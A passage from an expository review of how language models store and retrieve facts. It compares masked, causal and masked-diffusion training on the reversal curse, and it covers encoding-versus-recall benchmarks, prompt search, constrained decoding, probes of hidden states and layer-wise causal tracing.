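Allen-Zhu and Li next let the same network attend in both directions and trained it by masking, for almost twice as many steps. They masked each word with a probability of 15%, hiding all of its tokens together. In the test, they followed each question with one blank for each token in the answer. This revealed the answer's length to the masked model, a hint the causal model had not received.

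The masked model did well on birth dates and majors and poorly on cities, universities and employers. Varied biographies had raised the causal model to 96.6%, but they did not fix this in the masked model. It did poorly on the facts whose names contain words that predict one another.

When the program hides "Princeton" in "Princeton, NJ", it also hides "NJ" only 15% of the time. In the other 85% of cases the state is visible, and only the few New Jersey cities among the 200 in the data remain possible. The model can make most of its progress on the blank by learning which cities go with which state, and it gains much less from learning which city goes with Anya Briar Forger. When the program hides "NJ" and leaves "Princeton", the person matters even less. The test question hides the whole answer, which the model rarely had to fill in during training.

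A masked model can often predict a hidden word from the rest of a phrase instead of from the person's name, and longer phrases make this easier. When training masks one of the four words in "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", it also masks the other three only about 0.3% of the time (0.15³). In a birth date, the day and year don't indicate the month, so the model has to use the name to predict "October". It also has to use the name for the many majors that are single words.

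A causal model avoids this problem because it reads from left to right. It has to predict "Princeton" before it sees "NJ", so the remaining clue is the person.

Allen-Zhu and Li proposed this explanation after seeing which facts failed and did not test it by varying the masking rate, but it fits other evidence. Samuel suspected something similar when DeBERTa scored lower than GPT-3 on written answers. The masked Ettin models had 30% of tokens hidden for most of their training, so when one word of a two-word name was hidden, the other was visible 70% of the time. This may account for part of their low TriviaQA scores.

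### Asking for the name

In a companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) reversed the questions, asking who was born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton. Causal models scored close to zero, even when the question listed all six facts and asked only for a first name, and even when the training text contained five varied biographies of each person. Accuracy improved only after Allen-Zhu and Li rewrote the biographies to put some of the facts before the name.

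A model trained on "A is B" fails questions whose answer is A. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse. It is less severe in models trained on web text, partly because facts often appear on the web in both orders.

Allen-Zhu and Li dismissed BERT-style models as a remedy because these models had already done badly on ordinary questions about the same people. Masked training should still have an advantage in principle, because it includes predicting the first name in a sentence from the second.

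### The factorization curse

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, describe the reversal curse as one case of a more general problem. The predictions that multiply into a sentence's probability can come in any order. For two tokens there are two ways:

p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) = p(x₂) × p(x₁ | x₂)

A sentence's probability can be factored into predictions of one token at a time, in any order. In a valid probability distribution, multiplying these predictions gives the same result for every order. A six-token sentence has 720 such orders. A causal model trains only on the left-to-right order, and nothing in its training makes its predictions in other orders agree with that one.

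A model is said to suffer from the factorization curse if the probability it assigns to a text, found by multiplying its token predictions, changes when it predicts the tokens in a different order from the one it was trained on. Taken literally, this definition applies at least slightly to every real model. The curse is harmful when a model predicts well in the training order but fails in another, as when it completes "Kampala is the capital of" with "Uganda" but cannot produce "Kampala" when given "Uganda".

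Kitouni and colleagues tested this with made-up pairs of keys and values, each a short sequence of arbitrary tokens. All the pairs appeared in training, along with some of the questions. Forward questions give the key and ask for the value, and backward questions give the value and ask for the key. The models had to answer questions that were not in their training data:

| Training | Forward (%) | Backward (%) |
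| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal | 100 | 0 |
| Causal, also on the same text with its tokens reversed | 100 | 0 |
| Masked, 15% of tokens hidden | 21 | 22 |
| Masked, 40% hidden | 17 | 16 |
| Masked, 85% hidden | 27 | 28 |
| Uniform-rate masking | 100 | 100 |

Training on reversed tokens failed because it also reversed the names. From "Buenos Aires is the capital of Argentina", the model would learn to write "Aires" and then "Buenos", but the answer to a question must give the name in its normal order. Reversing the text while keeping each name intact solved the task, though this requires first marking where each name begins and ends.

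Uniform-rate masking, which masked diffusion uses, blanks out a varying share of the tokens. Kitouni and colleagues show that this amounts to training the model to predict tokens in all orders at once. They used a different architecture for each objective, but report consistent results with a single architecture for all of them.

They give two reasons why a fixed rate does badly. One is the problem with "Princeton, NJ": a name can be longer than the stretch that the program usually hides, so the model rarely has to produce the whole name from the rest of the sentence. Under uniform-rate masking, if one half of a two-token name is hidden, the other half is hidden too in two-thirds of cases, compared with 15% of cases at the usual fixed rate. (The chance of hiding both, averaged over all rates, is 1/3, and the chance of hiding one is 1/2.)

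The rarity of the required masking pattern in training cannot explain the whole table. Suppose the key and the value have two tokens each. To answer a backward question, a model needs training examples with both key tokens hidden and both value tokens visible. Random masking produces that pattern in 1.6% of examples at a 15% rate, 3.3% under uniform-rate masking, and 5.8% at a 40% rate. The model trained at 40% was trained on this pattern most often and still scored 16%. The other reason Kitouni and colleagues give is that a model trained at one rate performs poorly when a test hides a different share of tokens. That mismatch probably matters more on this task.

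The reversal curse also affects what a fact test measures. A causal model that learned "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" may fail the question "What is the capital of Uganda?" but pass a sentence-scoring test that uses the template "[Y] is the capital of [X]", which follows the order of the training text. BEAR averages over several templates, so its score can mix results from both word orders.

### Invented people and real text

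Uniform-rate masking has a smaller advantage on harder cases than the made-up pairs. Kitouni and colleagues tested models on biographies of 10,000 invented people. When asked for the birth date given the name, the causal model and the model with uniform-rate masking both scored 100%. When asked for the name given the birth date, the causal model scored 0% and the model with uniform-rate masking scored 68%. That second score was still rising long after the same model had reached 100% on birth dates.

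The fixed-rate models scored at most 8% on birth dates, a fact that Allen-Zhu and Li's masked model handled well. Allen-Zhu and Li hid whole words, trained on questions separately and gave the model the length of each answer. Any of these could account for the difference, so a failure with fixed-rate masking in one setup is weak evidence about masked models in general.

For a more realistic test, Kitouni and colleagues built WikiReversal from Wikipedia passages. One passage describes the Italian financier Agostino Magliani as a native of Laurino. The forward question asks where Magliani was born and the backward question asks who was born in Laurino. They trained three models of about 100 million parameters from scratch on the passages and 80% of the questions, and also adapted Mistral 7B, a causal model that had already trained on a large amount of text:

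| Model | Forward (%) | Backward (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal | 14 | 4.3 |
| Masked, 15% hidden | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Uniform-rate masking | 11 | 7.9 |
| Mistral 7B (causal, already trained) | 21 | 5.2 |

Averaged over the two directions, the causal model and the uniform-rate model both answer about 9% of the questions correctly, so uniform-rate masking did not make more facts retrievable overall on this test. It did spread the correct answers more evenly between the two directions. The causal model would therefore score higher than the uniform-rate model on a test with only forward questions and lower on one with only backward questions.

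In another version of the test, the training questions could include the reverse of a test question. The uniform-rate model then scored 66% forward and 46% backward, compared with 28% and 6.2% for the causal model. For example, after training on "Who was born in Laurino?" with its answer, the uniform-rate model could often work out where Magliani was born. This advantage came from short questions that isolate one fact, though, and the models learned much less from ordinary passages.

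### When masked models do answer reversed questions

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found much better results for masked training than Kitouni and colleagues had. In the 2026 paper, the training data stated most facts in both directions but the test facts only in the forward direction. The model was then given the entity that came second in the training sentence and had to supply the one that came first.

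The experiments used three main datasets. The first, Simple Reversal, consists of three-token statements about 1,000 entities, and the researchers trained a small model on it from scratch. The second consists of sentences comparing nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the third of descriptions of invented celebrities. For these two, they continued training BERT-large. They also tried a method for causal models that puts a copy of the text with blanks before the full text, so that the model must restore the missing words while still predicting from left to right. The causal model for the two language datasets was Gemma-3 with 4 billion parameters.

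| Reversed questions (%) | Masked model | Causal model with masked copy | Either, source never hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple Reversal | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Nonsense words | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

Ordinary causal training scored close to 0% throughout. The last column shows results from an experiment that never masked the source, so the model never had to predict it. The score fell to 0% on every dataset, which means that bidirectional attention is not enough, and the model must also practise producing the source from the target.

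In a further experiment, Coda-Forno and colleagues applied the same idea to forward questions. They trained a masked model on sentences of the form "A > B", sometimes hiding A and the relation but never B. The model processed B at every step but scored 0% when asked to complete "A > ____", because it had not learned to predict a token that it had seen only as context.

After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", the models never completed "glon are more dangerous than ____" with "femp", so they had learned more than that the two words go together.

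Coda-Forno and colleagues then tested whether a fact and its reverse share one representation inside the network. They recorded hidden states just before the model answered and found that the state for a forward fact was far from the state for its reverse. They also trained a classifier on the differences between hidden states to distinguish a fact and its reverse from a fact and some other fact. The classifier did no better than chance for the causal model with masked copies when the other fact was unrelated, or for the masked model when the other fact had the same source. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the model stores the two directions as separate entries.

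The evidence for separate entries is only suggestive. The distance comparison used 20 facts, and both tests could find only linear connections, as Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge. The forward and reversed questions also have different answers, so the hidden states just before those answers would differ somewhat even if the model used the same record for both.

### Why the fixed-rate results disagree

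BERT-style masking scored about 20% on made-up pairs in 2024 and up to 100% on reversed facts in 2026. The experiments differ in at least four ways:

| | Kitouni and colleagues, made-up pairs | Simple Reversal | Nonsense words | Invented celebrities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer | Several tokens | One token | A short invented word | A first and last name |
| Tokens hidden | 15%, 40% or 85% | One or two of three | 15% | 15% |
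| Facts trained in both directions | Some, through questions | 99% | 40% | 50% |
| Model already trained on English | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reversed questions (%) | 16 to 28 | 100 | 60.2 | 86.4 |

Simple Reversal avoids the "Princeton, NJ" problem because each answer is one token. Its masking is also far from BERT's usual random masking of 15% of tokens, which would leave a three-token sentence unchanged 61% of the time. Coda-Forno and colleagues instead masked chosen positions, and the masked model succeeded reliably only when these included both the source and the target.

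Answer length cannot be the only reason, since the celebrity names have at least two words and BERT-large still scored 86.4% with 15% masking. BERT-large had already processed billions of words of English text, which states relations in both directions, whereas the 2024 models were trained from scratch. Half of the celebrity facts also appeared in both directions, so the model saw examples of reversed statements.

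Training on many facts in both directions is not enough either. In WikiReversal, the training data included 80% of the questions in both directions, but the fixed-rate model correctly answered only about 3% of the rest. That model was smaller and had to extract the facts from full passages. Most likely, fixed-rate masking can teach reversed facts when answers are short or the model already knows the language, but it is much less reliable than uniform-rate masking on long answers learned from scratch. The experiments differ in several ways at once, so it is unclear how much each difference contributes.

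### Why masked diffusion eases the curse

Masked diffusion models such as LLaDA suffer less from the reversal curse. The usual explanation is that they are trained to fill in blanks using the text on both sides. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that this explanation is incomplete. Given the sentence "Power is Knowledge", the model is trained to complete "____ is Knowledge", but a reversed question has the form "Knowledge is ____". It is not obvious why training on the first should help with the second.

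They answer this for a network with a single attention layer. In such a network, each visible token adds to the score of every possible answer, and its contribution is a product:

contribution of B to the score of A = attention from the blank to B × Y(A, B)

Y(A, B) is a stored number that measures how strongly the presence of B supports A as the answer. Attention determines how much of that support reaches the blank. In most current models, a token's position affects only the attention, so Y(A, B) is the same wherever B appears.

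| Text | Answer | Stored number it uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power is ____ | Knowledge | Y(Knowledge, Power) |
| ____ is Knowledge | Power | Y(Power, Knowledge) |
| Knowledge is ____ | Power | Y(Power, Knowledge) |

Jeon and colleagues prove that a training step on "____ is Knowledge" raises Y(Power, Knowledge) and lowers the corresponding numbers for all wrong answers. The reversed question, "Knowledge is ____", uses the same number. It also needs enough attention on "Knowledge", which is now on the other side of the blank, and they prove that attention scores in the two arrangements are positively correlated. For rotary position encoding, which most current models use, the correlation is at least 0.337 for distances of up to 50 tokens. The proof assumes equal distances on both sides and a statistical pattern in the network's weights that real models may not have.

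This theory is consistent with the finding of separate entries, even though it describes storage as shared. The two arrangements share the link from Knowledge to Power, Y(Power, Knowledge). The link from Power to Knowledge is a different number, Y(Knowledge, Power), and causal training on "Power is Knowledge" strengthens only this second link. The theory also explains the drop to 0% when the program never hides the source, since Y(Power, Knowledge) then gets no training.

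BERT adds position information to each token's vector, so a token's contribution depends on its position, and a single number can no longer represent both orders. This suggests that BERT should transfer less from one side of the blank to the other, which may be one reason why Coda-Forno and colleagues got their results with data that contained many facts in both directions.

A single-layer model leaves out a lot. For example, it adds up the contributions of separate tokens, so after training on "femp are more dangerous than glon" it should favor "femp" whenever "glon" appears, but the trained models did not. Jeon and colleagues report that LLaDA and Dream, two large masked diffusion models, behave in ways that match the theory's predictions.

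Causal models can sometimes learn to retrieve facts in the reverse direction without training on any reversed text. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to training data that otherwise gave facts in one direction. A pretrained causal model with 1 billion parameters then answered 50% of reversed questions correctly, up from almost none.

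Their theory also concerns a one-layer network. Training on forward facts alone creates no links from B to A. The extra sentences force the network to link each name to itself, and the simplest set of weights that fits both kinds of sentence also has positive links from B to A. The proof assumes that the network represents a reversed relation, such as "wife" for "husband", as the exact opposite of the forward one. Half of the answers to reversed questions were still wrong, but the result shows that the reversal curse comes from the combination of causal training and ordinary text, and that changing the text alone can weaken it.

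### Masked diffusion and causal models at equal size and compute

Whether masked diffusion models know as many facts as causal models depends on what the comparison holds equal. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA as broadly competitive with causal models of equal size on general benchmarks. Dream, with 7 billion parameters, is less useful for this comparison because, unlike LLaDA, it was not trained from scratch. According to *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025), its developers started from the weights of the causal model Qwen-2.5-7B, so Dream may have inherited many of its facts from causal training.

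Diffusion and causal language models of the same size can need different amounts of training computation. In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models to measure how much more computation a diffusion model needs to predict unseen text as well as a causal one. Earlier work had estimated about 16 times as much. They found a ratio of 17.8 with the older scoring method, which gives only a bound on the probability of a text, and 12.8 with an exact score for the order in which the model fills its blanks.

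Most large diffusion models now write one block of 4 to 32 tokens at a time, from left to right, and use masked diffusion only inside the block. Together with a more efficient architecture, this reduced the compute needed to 7.8 times that of a causal model when blocks had 32 tokens, and to 3.0 times when they had 4.

Wang and colleagues also compared the models on eight benchmarks at equal compute. At the three largest budgets, the causal model had the best average, followed by the block models and then masked diffusion over the whole text. At the two smallest budgets, the order changed, but the differences were within noise. The benchmarks include school science questions, reading comprehension and everyday reasoning. The models picked answers by probability and did not have to produce a name or date from memory, so the ranking is weak evidence about factual recall. These two kinds of test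 gave opposite results on the Ettin models.

Masked diffusion models can outperform causal models when text is scarce, given enough computation. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 200 models on fixed datasets of 25 to 100 million tokens, with up to 800 passes over the data. Causal models did better with the amount of computation developers would normally use. On 100 million tokens, the causal models did best after 50 passes and then began to overfit, whereas the diffusion models were still improving at 500 passes and ended up ahead.

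Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute this to the random blanks, which make the model predict the same text in many different orders. Shuffling the biographies had a similar effect and greatly helped Allen-Zhu and Li's causal model. This similarity suggests that masked diffusion could help with facts that only a few documents mention. But Prabhudesai and colleagues mainly measured how well the models predict new text, and a model can improve at that without recalling more facts from its training text.

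Moving to blocks may also lose some of the advantage on reversed questions. A block model predicts each block from the text before it, so it is never trained to predict a word from text in a later block. With blocks of 4 tokens, "Kampala" and "Uganda" in "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" would often fall into different blocks, and the model would learn the link from Kampala to Uganda but not the reverse. With blocks of 32 tokens, most short sentences would fit inside one or two blocks. Small blocks, which let diffusion models train with the least compute, are therefore the most likely to bring back the reversal curse.

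## Facts that are stored but not retrieved

A wrong answer does not show whether a model never stored a fact or stored it but could not retrieve it. To find out, researchers have prompted models with text from their training data, asked for the same fact in hundreds of ways, and examined the network's internal workings.

### Measuring encoding and recall

Calderon and colleagues measure encoding and recall with WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 Wikipedia facts with ten tasks for each. One fact concerns the Scottish band Love and Money, which three former members of the band Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson:

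| Tasks | What the model receives | Right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completion | The start of the article, up to the word before Paterson's name | Bobby Paterson |
| Question in context | The same text, ending in a question about the bassist | Bobby Paterson |
| Two direct questions | Two wordings of "Who was the bassist?", without the article | Bobby Paterson |
| Two reverse questions | Two wordings of "Which band did he form?", without the article | Love and Money |
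| Four multiple-choice questions | The direct and reverse questions, each with four options | As above |

The completion task and the question in context test encoding. Both give the model about 100 words from the article, which never include the answer. The question in context is included because a model tuned for conversation may continue the article sensibly without giving the answer. The four questions without the article test recall.

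A model has encoded a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding tasks, and it knows the fact if it passes all four questions. It passes a task if more than half of its eight replies are correct, excluding any that the grader cannot mark.

Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the facts and wrote the questions. It kept only names that were the single correct answer given the preceding text but that a reader could not guess. It then searched the web for other valid answers, and a fact was dropped if any of its questions failed this check.

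Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models. These are some of the results, in per cent of facts:

| Model | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known with or without reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.4 | 87.7 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.8 | 84.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 66.1 | 76.7 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 76.4 | 36.8 | 45.8 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 42.9 | 10.5 | 14.6 |
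| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 14.3 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encode 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they fail to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall, not storage, now limits the accuracy of the best models.

Part of this gap comes from the definitions. Encoding requires one success in two tries, while recall requires four out of four. A model that passed every task 90% of the time, independently, would encode 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) and recall 66% (0.9⁴), a gap of 33 points even though it did equally well on every task. Real failures are not independent, so the definitions explain less than 33 points. GPT-5 got both direct questions right for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, so it failed to recall about 17% of them even when the question ran in the same direction as the article. Requiring the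 reverse questions as well roughly doubles that figure.

Calderon and colleagues also conclude that making a model larger adds to what it stores without necessarily improving recall. In the Gemma 3 family, recall failures rose from 13% of all facts at 1 billion parameters to 32% at 27 billion, but a model that has encoded few facts has few it can fail to recall. As a share of the facts each model had encoded, direct recall improved with size, from about 6% at 1 billion parameters to 24% at 4 billion and 47% at 27 billion.

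### Rare facts and reversed questions

Facts from little-read Wikipedia pages are much harder for models to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. It recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-viewed pages and 84.6% of those from the most-viewed. Researchers had usually attributed errors about obscure subjects to a lack of room to store the facts, but these figures suggest that a large model stores most of them. The contrast between the small gap in encoding and the large gap in recall may be a little exaggerated, because both encoding scores are too close to 100% to differ by much.

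Reversed questions show a similar pattern. GPT-5 answered both reverse questions for 74% of its encoded facts, nine percentage points below its score on direct questions. When the models could choose from four options, though, reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have linked the two names in both directions and only have trouble producing the one that came first in the text.

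The multiple-choice result has another possible explanation. Both encoding tasks ask for the name that comes later in the article, so a model that has stored only the link from Love and Money to Paterson still counts as having encoded the fact. If networks store the two directions separately, as Coda-Forno and colleagues' experiments suggest, some of these recall failures happen because the model never stored the reverse link. Choosing the right option doesn't rule this out, because the options include "Love and Money", and the model can use the forward link to check whether Paterson was that band's bassist.

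### What reasoning recovers

When models trained to reason do so in writing before they answer, they recover 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly. For facts that they had not encoded, the share is at most about a fifth. Reasoning helps most where direct recall is weakest. It raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reversed questions and 12 points on direct ones, which cut the gap between them from nine points to two.

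One of three explanations Calderon and colleagues considered is that reasoning might make the replies more varied, so that one of the eight is more likely to be right by chance. In that case a model would get more facts right at least once but not more facts right nearly every time. The Gemini and GPT-5 models improved on both measures, which rules out variety as the main cause. The Gemma 3 models were not trained to reason and did so only because the prompt told them to. They got more facts right at least once but became less consistent, as one would expect from more varied guessing.

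Another explanation is deduction from other facts. For the Oasis question from earlier, a model could reason that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a well-known club there. Calderon and colleagues favour a third explanation, that writing about the band's early days makes the stored answer easier to retrieve. They point out that recalling these facts takes only one step and that the gains are mostly on encoded facts. Both points are suggestive, but deduction could also help mostly with encoded facts, because a model that never stored where Oasis first played probably also lacks the related facts it would need to deduce the answer. For reversed questions, a model could also list a few candidate bands and check each one by recalling where it first played.

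### The encoding test is a fill-in test

The completion task closely resembles masked-token probing. In both, the tester takes a sentence that states a fact, removes the object, and checks what the model puts there. The encoding test avoids several problems of masked-token probing. Answers can have any length, a language model grades them, and the wording comes from the source instead of a stiff template. Shaier and colleagues had found that natural sentences roughly doubled the scores of masked models on T-REx, so a 100-word passage should bring out still more knowledge.

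More context also makes the answer easier to guess. The Love and Money passage mentions the city, the year, the style of music and three other members of the band. Cao and colleagues showed with BERT-large that text placed before a blank can raise the score even when it doesn't contain the answer. Choosing facts that are hard to guess limits this, and the smallest Gemma model's encoding score of 14.3% suggests that few of the answers are easy to guess from the passage. But a much stronger model will guess better. Running the same test on passages about invented people, much as Saynova and colleagues used invented names, would measure how often such a model guesses correctly.

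Reciting a passage is also a weak form of knowing a fact. When Allen-Zhu and Li's training data had only one biography per person, the encoding test would count the employers as encoded, although the model could rarely produce them outside the recited text. It is misleading to say that the model has stored such a fact but cannot retrieve it, because the fact is tied to the whole passage and not to the person. Training on the fact in more varied wording would fix this, but that is closer to adding knowledge than to improving access.

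Calderon and colleagues did not test any masked models. A masked model could do the completion task if the tester replaced the answer with blanks, but the tester would again have to decide how many blanks to use.

### How much the best prompt proves

Searching for prompts is another way to look for facts that an ordinary question misses. Zhao and colleagues designed BELIEF to query each fact in many wordings, so it can score a model in three ways. The average score covers all wordings, the best-template score uses the template that works best for each relation, and the best-per-fact score counts a fact as stored if any prompt produces the right answer.

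| Model (%) | Average prompt | Best template per relation | Best prompt per fact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-large, whole-word masking | 14 | 45 | 66 |
| Llama2-7B, no demonstrations | 34 | 66 | 82 |
| Llama3-8B, no demonstrations | 34 | 71 | 88 |
| Phi3-small, no demonstrations | 43 | 68 | 86 |
| Llama3-8B, four demonstrations | 73 | 77 | 86 |

Zhao and colleagues treat the last column as an approximate upper limit on the facts that each model holds. They note that the gap between the best template and the best prompt for each fact mostly remains even with demonstrations, so different wordings work best for different facts. This may explain why Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording. Their tests compared success rates over all the facts, and the rate stays the same if a rewording lets a model retrieve some facts but stops it from retrieving as many others.

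The best-per-fact score gives a model a very large number of attempts. MyriadLAMA has about 263 prompts per fact on average, from 100 templates and two or three names for each subject. Suppose that a relation has 20 equally likely answers and that a model with no information picks one at random for each prompt. The chance that at least one of 100 independent prompts hits the right answer is

1 − (19/20)^100 = 99.4%

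With enough independent prompts, a model that had stored nothing would therefore look as if it had stored everything.

Real prompts fall well short of this extreme. For 34% of the facts, BERT was wrong on every prompt, which would practically never happen with independent guesses among 20 answers. A model's attempts are not independent because it tends to repeat its answer when a tester rewords the question. BERT's answers agreed for 15% of pairs of wordings, compared with the 5% expected from random picks among 20. At that rate of agreement, BERT gave at least six different answers per fact on average (1 / 0.15 is about 6.7). Six different answers picked at random from the 20 would include the right one 30% of the time.

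The formula for a test with skewed answers gives a rough correction. If k is the share of facts that the model has stored and it gets 30% of the others by luck, then

0.66 = k + (1 − k) × 0.30

and k is about 51%. This is only an illustration. Many of BERT's answers are of the wrong type and waste an attempt, which lowers the share that luck can find. On the other hand, six is the minimum number of different answers, and the common answers in LAMA-UHN are easier to hit than one in 20. BERT may have stored well over 14% of these facts, but the 66% is not a count of them.

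Llama3-8B's 88% is even more doubtful. Without demonstrations, the model rarely answered in one word, and the grading allows a longer reply to include several guesses. Calderon and colleagues' encoding standard is much harder to meet by luck, because it allows two attempts instead of 263 and requires most of the replies to at least one of them to contain the right answer.

The figure for the best template per relation is safer but still biased, because Zhao and colleagues chose each template by its score on the test facts and let each fact use whichever name for its subject worked best.

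### Restricting the answers

El Hamdani and colleagues bring out stored facts in another way, with retrieval-constrained decoding. This method allows only names that the database records for the relation. They conclude from the higher scores that ordinary tests underestimate what models have stored.

Chance can't explain much of the gain. SmolLM2, a model with only 135 million parameters, scored 2.5% on YAGO-QA under the same restriction, less than the 5.1% it would get by always giving the most common answer for each relation. So the list doesn't help much when a model has stored few of the facts. Some of Llama-3.1-70B's gains were very large. On questions about singers' voice types, it scored 0% when writing freely and 45.3% with the restriction, which suggests that it had the information but kept giving it in a form that the grader rejected.

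El Hamdani and colleagues also tried putting the list of names in the prompt. On the relations with lists short enough to fit, this worked nearly as well as the restriction for Llama-3.1-8B, with an F1 of 32.5% against 33.0%. But for a smaller model, SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion parameters, the list in the prompt lowered the score from 8.0% when writing freely to 4.3%, while the restriction raised it to 14.6%.

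The restricted method falls between question answering and BEAR as a test of storage. It shows that the model ranks the right name above the others on the list, which may reflect only partial information about the subject. Most of Llama-3.1-70B's gain disappeared with a much longer list, so much of what the method measures is the ability to choose among a few hundred or thousand names of the right type.

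### Hidden knowledge in internal states

A model might also have information about the right answer that never affects what it writes. Gekhman, Ben-David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define this as hidden knowledge and measure it by comparing two scores for the same set of answers. For each question, they collect right and wrong answers and pair every right one with every wrong one:

knowledge of a question = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

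If the right answers are "Kampala" and "Kampala City" and the wrong ones are "Entebbe", "Jinja" and "Nairobi", there are six pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and a score that ranks the right answer higher in five of them gets 83%. The external score uses the probabilities the model gives to the answer's tokens. The internal score comes from a classifier trained on the model's hidden states. Hidden knowledge is the amount by which the internal result exceeds the external one.

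Across three open models, the internal result was higher by a relative average of 40%. In some cases the classifier ranked the answers perfectly even though the model never wrote the right answer in 1,000 attempts. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, likewise report that hidden states carry more information about whether an answer is true than researchers had recognised, and that testers can use this information to detect errors.

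This evidence shares a weakness with AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt. Researchers train the classifier on labeled answers, so it can learn patterns that help it sort answers even if the model hasn't stored the fact. It might learn, for instance, that answers of the wrong type are usually false. Orgad and colleagues also found that such classifiers work on tasks similar to those they were trained on but fail on different ones. One would not expect this if the classifiers relied on a general record of what is true.

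*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) offers a different account of what the classifiers detect. The paper disturbed hidden states, measured the effect on the answers, and found that models produce wrong answers based on a strong association through nearly the same internal steps as right ones. Naming Sydney as the capital of Australia would be an error of this kind. On this account, the hidden states mainly show whether the model is drawing on something it stored about the subject, and much less whether the answer is correct.

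Calderon and colleagues suggest that hidden knowledge may consist of facts that a model would recall in the right context. It would then be the same thing as their encoded but unrecalled facts, measured in a different way. Outside researchers cannot check this on the commercial models in the study because their weights and hidden states are not public.

### Facts inside BERT

A transformer processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer updates the vector for every token. BERT-base has 12 layers, and ordinary masked-token probing uses only the output of the last. In *BERTnesia*, Wallat, Singh and Anand (2020) ran LAMA on all 12. They kept BERT's own weights fixed and trained a separate output head for each layer to turn that layer's vector for the blank into a probability for every word.

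BERT's accuracy rose slowly through the early layers and steeply after the eighth. But its last layer missed 18% of the T-REx facts that at least one layer got right. For "Rocky Balboa was born in ____", Philadelphia ranked first in the tenth layer but 26th in the last.

Further training on other tasks made more facts harder to recover from BERT's final layer. In the original model, an earlier layer scored higher than the last one on 7% of relations. After training to answer reading questions, the share was 43%. All the versions scored about the same up to the sixth layer, so the further training seems to have changed what the later layers do while the earlier layers kept their facts. In a masked model, then, a fact can be stored in an earlier layer but not retrieved at the last one.

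The 18% may be too high. It counts a fact as found if any of 12 layers gets it right, which leaves room for luck, though far less than trying 263 prompts does. Each output head also has about 24 million parameters, over a fifth as many as BERT-base. Wallat and colleagues trained the heads on Wikipedia text, so the heads could have learned some facts on their own.

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2022) traced BERT's correct answers to small groups of neurons in its feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token separately. Suppressing a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer, and amplifying them raised it.

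*Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (Haviv et al., 2022) compared BERT with the causal model GPT-2 on idioms such as "play it by ear", because the last word is very hard to guess without having seen the phrase. In both models, the early layers moved the right word to the top of the ranking while its probability stayed low, and the later layers then raised its probability sharply. These two stages were not clear for idioms that a model got wrong.

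Haviv and colleagues repeated the analysis with facts, using only GPT-2 medium, and found the same stages. The probability began to rise at about the 16th of 24 layers, two-thirds of the way up, and BERT-base's accuracy on LAMA increases sharply from about the same relative depth. The comparison is rough because the two studies read the layers in different ways, but it gives no sign that masked and causal training put facts at very different depths.

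### Causal tracing in GPT-type models

Causal tracing is the standard method for finding which parts of a causal model matter for a fact. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, applied it to 17 models. For a prompt such as "The capital of Uganda is", it works like this:

1. Run the model normally and save its internal values.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Uganda", so that the probability of "Kampala" falls.
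3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one internal value from the normal run.
4. Measure how much of the probability comes back.

indirect effect = p(Kampala, with one value restored) − p(Kampala, noisy)

A large effect means the restored part carries information needed for the answer. Averaging this effect over many prompts shows which layers and components matter most.

In GPT and Llama models, the largest effects at the subject's last token came from early feed-forward blocks, as earlier work on GPT had found. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built from Qwen, they came from early attention layers. When Choe and colleagues instead switched off whole groups of layers, early attention again mattered more in Qwen.

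A third test disagreed. It restored the useful values but kept one component in its noisy state, and measured how much of the effect disappeared:

| Model | Effect lost without attention (%) | Effect lost without feed-forward blocks (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 10.8 | 89.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 8.3 | 83.6 |

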